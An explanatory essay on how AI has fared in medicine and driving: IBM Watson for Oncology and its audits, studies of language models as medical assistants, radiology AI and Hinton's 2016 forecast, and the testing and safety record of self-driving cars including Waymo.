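Unlike most Jeopardy! answers, medical answers often don't appear explicitly in any document, as Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) explain in *WatsonPaths*. One of their examples is a diabetic woman with failing kidneys, a low haemoglobin level and red blood cells of normal size and colour. To diagnose her, a doctor has to know that kidneys produce a hormone called erythropoietin and that a shortage of it causes this kind of anaemia, then connect those facts to her failing kidneys.

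The IBM team built WatsonPaths to break medical cases into smaller questions, put these to Watson and combine the answers. On 500 multiple-choice questions from medical exam preparation books, a version of Watson adapted to medicine got 42% right and WatsonPaths got 48%. A simple text search got 31%, and guessing would have got about 20%. The exam format was still easier than hospital practice, because it listed the possible answers and guaranteed that one was correct.

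Questions in cancer treatment often have no established right answer. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American, describes three specialists teaching Watson what to recommend when bladder cancer has persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. No randomised trial had settled whether surgery or more chemotherapy was better. Other answers went out of date quickly. After one conference presentation, treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed worldwide within a week, and Watson's trainers struggled to keep up.

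A quiz player can also skip a hard clue, but a doctor must do something for every patient, and advice is most useful in the hard cases. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) pointed out that 80% confidence was enough for Watson to bet money on an answer, but a diagnosis made with that confidence would have a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

### The MD Anderson project and its audit

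The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced its own Watson system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, in October 2013. It was supposed to read the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients, advise on their care and match patients with clinical trials. The hospital put the project on hold in late 2016, after spending $62.1 million.

University auditors found that MD Anderson had skirted procurement rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017). MacSurfer reports that most of the contracts with IBM and the consultancy PwC were awarded without competitive bidding. According to a Forbes account of the audit, which Best Practice AI quotes, the project also switched from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned pilots at two other hospitals never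 happened.

The audit reviewed purchasing, so it is strong evidence of poor management but weak evidence about the quality of the system's advice. IBM maintained that the system agreed with experts 90% of the time and was fit to deploy, according to MM+M. In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, the commentator Thomas Dinsmore blames the project's leadership and suspects the outside pilots failed because no hospital would upload confidential records to IBM's cloud.

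Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to extract information from medical records full of abbreviations, mistakes and each doctor's own shorthand. She also said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which subgroups respond to which treatment. The audit had criticised Chin, so she had reason to blame the technology. But Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, found that Watson struggled with medical text in many other projects too.

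### Sloan Kettering's opinions in software

IBM developed Watson for Oncology, the product it sold to hospitals, in a separate partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. A clinician entered a patient's details, and the software sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

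Scientific American reports that Sloan Kettering's doctors specified which treatments suited which patients, though many users believed that these recommendations came from an analysis of the world's research. Watson searched the literature only for articles to display beside a recommendation, and it did not learn from whether earlier patients had lived or died. The victory at Jeopardy! was therefore poor evidence for this product, because Watson did not choose treatments with the ability that had won the quiz.

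In 2018 STAT obtained slides that an IBM Watson Health executive had presented internally a year earlier. The slides described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warned against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. According to the documents, the problem was Watson's training, in which one or two doctors had worked through a small number of invented cases.

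Sloan Kettering replied that the bad recommendations arose during system testing and never reached real patients. It also defended the use of invented cases, saying that old records reflect old standards of care. Fortune (2018) likewise reported that no patients were harmed. But the slides also include a more basic complaint from a doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida, who told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

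### What agreement with a tumour board measures

Researchers mostly evaluated Watson for Oncology by concordance, the share of cases in which it agreed with a hospital's doctors. These doctors were often a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) found 26 such studies, with concordance rates from 23% to 96%.

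Watson's rate of agreement with the board depends heavily on what counts as agreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) had full details for 1,738 cases in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*. Watson listed the board's choice as "recommended" in 55% of them and "for consideration" in another 29%, so the same data give a rate of either 55% or 84%. Watson advised against the board's choice in almost 10% of cases and did not cover the treatment or the case in the remaining 6%.

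Rates also varied within countries, as figures collected in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* show.

| Country | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | Lung, 96% | Colon, 81% |
| China | Lung, 97% | Breast, 79% |
| Thailand, past cases | Rectal, 94% | Cervical, 56% |
| Thailand, new cases | Colon, 95% | Ovarian, 63% |

Some of this variation is probably chance. In Thailand, agreement on cervical cancer was 56% for past cases but 78% for new ones. Much of the rest reflects differences in medical practice. Thai oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, while Watson followed American ones. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. A Danish hospital found only 33% agreement, complained that Watson relied too much on American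 studies, and decided not to buy it. For most cancers, agreement was also lower once the disease had spread, when there is usually less evidence to guide treatment.

Even perfect agreement between Watson and a tumour board would not show that patients benefit. If Watson always agrees with the board, the board gains nothing from it except perhaps reassurance. If they disagree, either could be right. According to IBM, Watson agreed with 73% of the tumour board's original decisions at Manipal Hospitals in India, but with 90% after the board reconsidered the same cases in the light of newer research.

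A clinical trial could have settled whether patients lived longer or suffered less when their doctors used Watson, but as of 2017 IBM had not run one. Andrew Norden, who had recently left IBM, compared the demand for one to asking for a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison fails because the benefit of a parachute is obvious, whereas cancer patients had oncologists with or without Watson, so it was not obvious how much Watson added.

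### Capability or deployment?

Better deployment would have removed some of the obstacles. At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing patients' details into Watson, and connecting it to the hospital's records could have avoided this. IBM could have adapted the software to local drugs and insurance, as some hospitals did themselves. Even if the MD Anderson project had still failed, better management would have reduced its cost.

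Even if IBM had done all this well, a hospital with good oncologists would have gained little from quick access to the opinions of Sloan Kettering's doctors, because its own doctors mostly shared them already. When Bumrungrad Hospital in Thailand added local treatments to Watson, its doctors saw no point in having the system repeat what they had just taught it. Watson was more valuable where specialists were scarce. At a hospital in Mongolia with no oncologists, generalists followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time, though nobody had measured whether their patients did better.

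Watson therefore failed mainly because it was not capable enough. It could not read records reliably, reason well about unfamiliar patients or discover better treatments from data, and IBM's larger promises required all three. Poor deployment made the failure more expensive and probably lowered the agreement rates abroad.

### Language models with patients and clinicians

Today's language models don't share Watson's main weakness. They score far higher on medical exams and can reason about a patient described in ordinary prose. Whether they help people is a separate question. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study led from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

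Researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants listed the conditions they had considered and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search. Each group gave 600 responses, which the researchers compared with doctors' answers.

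When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts show two places where the models' knowledge got lost. The first was the conversation itself.

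| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentions one in conversation with a participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told they needed emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

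The second loss came afterwards, when participants had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were barely better than the models at picking out the correct ones.

Standard tests did not predict any of this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with language models acting as patients didn't help much either, since the simulated patients did better than real people and their results were at best weakly related to theirs.

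The study is a limited guide to 2026 because its participants were not ill and it took place in 2024 with models now several generations old. The models also chose the wrong action in more than four cases in ten when tested alone, so their capability was still part of the problem. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but Bean and colleagues warn that higher exam scores alone would not show this.

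A study in Nairobi had more encouraging results with one of the same models, GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health, covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had access to an assistant called AI Consult, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits for mistakes. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

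AI Consult avoided both losses in the Oxford study. It worked from the notes clinicians were already typing into the medical record, so nobody had to decide what information to give it. It checked the clinician's decisions and showed a green, yellow or red signal, interrupting only for serious concerns. The clinicians also had the training to judge its advice.

Penda needed several attempts to get this far. An early system used decision trees (fixed sequences of questions) for common conditions, but could not handle the variety of patients. An earlier assistant based on a language model improved care somewhat, but Penda still had to fit it into clinicians' routines, avoid flooding them with alerts, and persuade them to use it.

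The Penda result is better evidence of usefulness than any of Watson's agreement rates because it comes from real visits and includes a comparison group. But it does not show that patients' health improved. The reviewers judged errors from written records, which may improve simply because an assistant prompts clinicians to write more down, and patients did not report significantly better outcomes. Both organisations also had an interest in a good result.

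Evidence on cancer treatment is much thinner. The 2026 review by Wu and colleagues includes 15 studies that compared language models' recommendations with those of tumour boards, and eight of the studies had 20 patients or fewer. The review's search ended in February 2025, so it doesn't cover newer models or any later trials. Wu and colleagues call for larger prospective studies that measure patients' outcomes, which is the evidence that Watson for Oncology lacked when hospitals were buying it.

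## Radiology: accurate software and a growing profession

Radiology, the medical specialty of interpreting X-rays and other scans, is a better guide than Watson for Oncology to what happens when software does a skilled task well. Watson was too weak for the job IBM sold it to do, while AI soon matched doctors at parts of radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do radiologists' tasks better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

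Hinton has since revised the forecast. He told the New York Times in Lohr's *A.I. Was Coming for Radiologists’ Jobs* (2025) that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he added that he hadn't known enough about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and spent his days interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists helping on a few difficult ones.

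### How an image classifier is scored

An image classifier scores each scan for how likely it is to show a particular disease, and the software raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who get an alarm, and specificity is the share of patients without it who don't. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Software that raised an alarm for every patient would have 100% sensitivity and zero specificity.

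Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which covers every possible threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, but when a disease is rare, most alarms from even a fairly specific test are false.

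### Why scores fall at a new hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions and 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

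The researchers had labelled 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays as showing pneumonia but only about 1% of the NIH's, so a network could score well by recognising the hospital. They trained a second network to identify the source of each X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two institutions. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

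| Patients used to test the network | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

When all the patients came from one hospital, so that recognising the hospital didn't help, the network did no better than in Indiana. So the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 was mostly due to an inflated score at the hospitals where it was trained. Some drops were real, though. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH.

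Zech and colleagues confirmed the explanation by changing the mix of patients used in training. When pneumonia was equally common at both training institutions, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they made pneumonia 99 times as common at Mount Sinai, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so a developer who looked only at the first score would have picked the network that did worse in Indiana.

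The Indiana results also show that false alarms can far outnumber detected cases when a disease is rare. With a threshold meant to catch at least 95% of cases, the original network detected pneumonia in 38 of the 39 patients who had it, but also raised about 2,900 false alarms among the 3,768 patients who did not.

Testing at more hospitals won't expose every shortcut. A network might detect collapsed lungs from the chest tubes doctors use to treat them, and so miss untreated patients at any hospital. Epic's sepsis tool relied on antibiotics in a similar way.

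### Products, training posts and pay

Companies brought products to market despite poor results at new hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* puts the radiology total at 1,164 by March 2026. The FDA's September update listed 1,614 devices across all of medicine, according to IntuitionLabs.

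These totals overstate the number of products that read scans. Robert Ochs, an FDA official whom Allyn quotes in a bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America, says the totals also include tools for measuring organs, taking images and sorting urgent cases. Almost all the devices went through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A 510(k) clearance is not evidence that hospitals use a product or that patients benefit from it.

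Meanwhile, hospitals kept training radiologists. American programmes offered a record 1,478 posts in March 2026, 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). AuntMinnie (2026) reports that there were about 1,300 posts in 2022 and that programmes filled nearly 98% of those offered in 2026. The number of applicants for diagnostic radiology has fallen by 15.5% since 2023, according to APDR, the association of programme directors. Fear of AI may have put some students off, but about 2,000 still applied for some 1,250 posts.

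Vacancy rates reached a record in 2025, according to the writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes at length. She puts radiologists' average income that year at $520,000, up 48% since 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at $571,000. American consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so most of the increase Mousa reports was inflation. That makes the rise in pay weaker evidence of booming demand, though pay clearly hasn't collapsed.

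The Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to over 400. However, a famous hospital can grow at the expense of others, and expected national growth is slower. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to rise by 26% over 30 years, or less than 1% a year, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

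Some reports of shortages are about radiologic technologists, who take the scans, rather than radiologists, who interpret them. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, say that the San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 technologists. This shortage has little bearing on Hinton's forecast, which was about radiologists.

### Why hospitals still want radiologists

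Most AI products in radiology look for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. To cover a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would need dozens of them, and would get a list of separate answers instead of a description of the patient. False alarms also add up. If a hospital ran 20 such tools, each with a specificity of 95% and independent errors, 64% of healthy patients would trigger at least one. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every alarm.

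A narrow tool can still save a lot of time if it replaces a chore. At the Mayo Clinic, Theodora Potretzke used to measure kidneys largely by hand. Software now measures them instantly, which she says saves her 15 to 30 minutes per image. She doesn't let the software interpret the result.

Interpreting images also takes up only about a third of radiologists' time, according to Mousa. The rest goes to work such as supervising scans, advising doctors and teaching, which would remain even if software read every image instantly. This explains why the profession has survived but not why it has grown, since a hospital with the same number of scans would then need fewer radiologists.

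Liability, payment rules and regulation also protect radiologists' jobs. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis, because one faulty system could harm far more patients than one careless doctor. Health insurers generally pay for a doctor's interpretation, so a hospital that replaced the doctor with software could lose the fee. In April 2026 the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review, AuntMinnie reported. But these rules matter most for software that could work alone. As long as each product covers only one finding, a hospital needs a radiologist for everything else, whoever is liable.

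Hinton now emphasises that if AI makes reading scans cheaper, doctors will order more of them, and there may be more work for radiologists in total. The economist Ilian Mihov gives a similar explanation in Feng's *Has AI really raised productivity?* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This can happen, but demand would have to rise a lot. If AI lets radiologists read 25% more scans an hour, the number of scans must rise by more than 25% before hospitals need more radiologists. Yet if reading makes up a quarter of the price of a scan, the price falls by only 5%, which seems unlikely to increase demand that much. Demand could rise more where patients are waiting for a radiologist, because faster reading would shorten the wait even if the price stayed the same.

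Ageing populations need more scans with or without AI, and this is probably a larger cause of the growth so far. The demand argument also depends on AI having made reading scans much faster, and the experimental evidence for that is mixed.

### Giving radiologists the AI's opinion

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For some cases, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, or both. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

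CheXpert alone had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its estimates with the radiologists' judgement would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they adjusted their own towards them, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

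The AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when the AI was unsure. The estimates also helped radiologists who were uncertain but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a patient was healthy.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. They used the formula

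log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's estimate is among patients with the disease than among those without it. If a radiologist reasons correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio takes account of what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists' b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had read.

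Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 1. The AI then gives an estimate that is twice as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If this estimate were independent of what the radiologist saw, the odds should rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. But if it is based on the same shadow, the radiologist has already counted that evidence, and the odds should hardly change.

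Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. The cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar also recommend dividing up the work, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, though Rajpurkar co-authored the experiment. The participants had seen only fifty example cases with the AI's output beforehand, and radiologists might learn to use it better over months of daily work. The experiment also used an academic model from 2019, CheXpert, and its main results cover just two broad types of abnormality.

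### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

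Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that reading workload fell by 44% and radiologists found 29% more cancers. That reduction means nearly nine in ten mammograms got one reading instead of two. Countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, couldn't save time this way.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a mammogram that seemed normal. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 cancers).

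The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. It narrowly did so, as the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. AusDoc's headline is therefore too strong. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers acknowledging that the trial was too small to establish that AI was better on this measure.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. Going by these percentages, radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the remaining 65 would presumably have been found later, when they were harder to treat, while others might never have needed treatment. Longer follow-up would help separate the two groups.

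MASAI is still the best evidence here that AI can save radiologists' time without making care noticeably worse. Many Swedish regions have started using the method, and Kristina Lång, who led the study, says adopting it requires little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems. Breast radiologists are scarce in Sweden, so the time saved is more likely to shorten queues than to eliminate jobs.

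### Reading without a radiologist

Some AI systems can now draft an interpretation of a scan or suggest diagnoses, as Kay Wu (2026) describes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. If a general-purpose model could reliably report everything on a scan, hospitals would no longer need dozens of separate tools. But a radiologist who has to check every draft may not save much time, and Wu warns that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Such models are also a challenge for regulators, according to MedTech Dive. A company can test a nodule detector on nodules, but a model that reports on everything needs testing on many conditions, some very rare.

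Cleared products still mostly assist radiologists. Agarwal's results suggest that AI could read some chest X-rays alone, and the obvious next step from MASAI would be to let AI read the lowest-risk mammograms alone. MASAI didn't test that, because at least one radiologist read every image.

Hinton was right about what software could do on particular tasks but wrong about reading scans as a whole. CheXpert appeared three years after his forecast and outperformed most radiologists on the findings tested. Radiologists were still reading scans ten years after the forecast, the longest he had allowed. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he now says he underestimated the time by about a factor of three, which would move his five-year forecast to about 2031.

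Hinton's advice about training was wrong. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so those who started in 2016 qualified in about 2021 and found plenty of work. As Gans points out, Hinton's expertise covered whether AI could make a diagnosis, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work and what else radiologists do.

Gans thinks that radiologists' success should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers elsewhere. That inference is reasonable for jobs where AI can do only isolated tasks. Radiologists' success is weaker evidence about more general systems, because they haven't yet had to compete with software that can reliably read a whole scan and write the report. Students who begin training in 2026 may have to compete with such software by the time they qualify in about 2031.

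## Self-driving cars: from demonstrations to paid service

Engineers showed in 2005 that a vehicle could drive itself for 132 miles, but the public couldn't hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. The software in a driverless taxi has to be reliable before a company can sell rides, because there is no driver to correct its mistakes. Radiology software, by contrast, can be useful while it still makes mistakes, because a radiologist also reads the scan.

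### The desert races and the forecasts that followed

In March 2004 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile course, and the best covered 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry finished first in just under seven hours.

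The third contest, in November 2007, took place in a mock city on a closed air base, where vehicles had to merge, park and take turns at junctions. They shared the roads with each other and with professional drivers. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and DARPA says the result proved that autonomous driving in cities could become a reality.

That was a fair description, but the conditions made the task easier. Teams received a map of the road network a day in advance, and the winner averaged about 14 miles per hour. Organisers admitted only 11 of 35 semi-finalists to the final, mainly for safety reasons, and often paused vehicles remotely when a situation looked dangerous.

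Within a decade, executives were giving dates for commercial use:

- In December 2015 Elon Musk expected Teslas to drive themselves in any conditions, on any road, in about two years, according to Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*.
- In August 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021, as Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*.
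- In September 2016 the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, John Zimmer, wrote in *Lyft Co-Founder* that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years.
- In November 2017 General Motors (GM) told investors it would be ready for large-scale use in the most complex environments in 2019. Its president, Dan Ammann, added the condition "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*.

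None of these came true on time. Tesla didn't even manage the coast-to-coast demonstration it had promised for 2017, as The Drive's *Tesla Still Planning Coast-To-Coast Autonomous Drive* recounts. But some forecasts missed by much more than others. In 2022, three years after GM's date, the public could take driverless rides in San Francisco, where driving is about as complex as anywhere in America. Zimmer's forecast also required the cars to spread across the country, and in 2026 they are still far from providing most rides. Nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself on any road in any conditions.

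### What a test drive can show

Human drivers have many crashes in total but few per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives US rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. That is one death every 92 million miles and one reported crash every 526,000 miles.

The six finishers in 2007 covered about 330 miles between them. A crash-free run over that distance would have been more likely than not even for cars that crashed once every 526 miles, a thousand times as often as human drivers.

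Kalra (2017) told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* that a road test could show that an autonomous car has basic driving skills, but not how safe it is. The test doesn't prove that a human driver is safe either, but examiners know roughly how people who pass go on to drive. At the time, they had no such experience with software.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving would be enough. As with the ten-step job, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, where F is the chance of a death in any one mile. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, n has to be so large that a fleet exactly as deadly as they are would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

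(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the same method would require about 435 million miles.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than human drivers, if it has no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
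| Its failure rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That it is better, if it is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first two rows use 95% confidence, and the last also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could never establish the safety of autonomous cars before their release. Companies would need other evidence, such as simulations, and some uncertainty would still remain.

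### Why the last failures took longest to fix

Rare failures also slow engineering. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars drives 60,000 miles a day. A fault that occurs every 1,000 miles turns up 60 times a day, so engineers can try a fix and see within a day or so whether it worked. A fault that occurs every million miles turns up about once in 17 days, and confirming a fix takes months. Each time reliability improves tenfold, engineers need roughly ten times as much driving to find and check the same number of faults. Simulation reduces the driving needed, but engineers can only simulate situations they have met or imagined.

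Self-driving cars can encounter odd situations on the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone.

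In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials concluded that the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

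### Why disengagement counts misled people

During the years of testing, the most widely quoted measure of progress was miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurred when the software handed back control or the test driver took over for safety reasons. California required companies to report their disengagements each year, and journalists and investors used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

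A cautious takeover and a narrowly avoided crash each added one to the count. Only some takeovers prevented an accident, and companies had to reconstruct events afterwards to find out which. Google said that humans had caused all of the dozen or more accidents involving its cars, but Fortune (2016) noted that Google's test drivers had prevented the cars from causing another 13.

A company could also improve its score by choosing easier roads. Suppose its cars disengage every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 500 miles downtown. If it splits 100,000 miles equally between the two, it reports 105 disengagements, or one every 950 miles. If it drives 90% of those miles in the suburbs with the same software, it reports 29, or one every 3,450 miles.

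The count also depended on the test drivers, since a nervous driver takes over far more often than one who is looking at a phone. An inattentive driver like the one in Tempe would therefore have made the software look better.

### Waymo's paid service in 2026

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The trade group NetChoice put the weekly figure at more than 500,000 in 2026.

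Waymo opened its robotaxi service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October it announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars that month and reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Most of the cars are in a few areas. Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver.

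Waymo's competitors include Amazon's Zoox, which has launched in Las Vegas, and the Chinese company Baidu, which began charging for fully driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. But Waymo publishes by far the most useful safety data.

### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while the company would have expected about 58 from human drivers.

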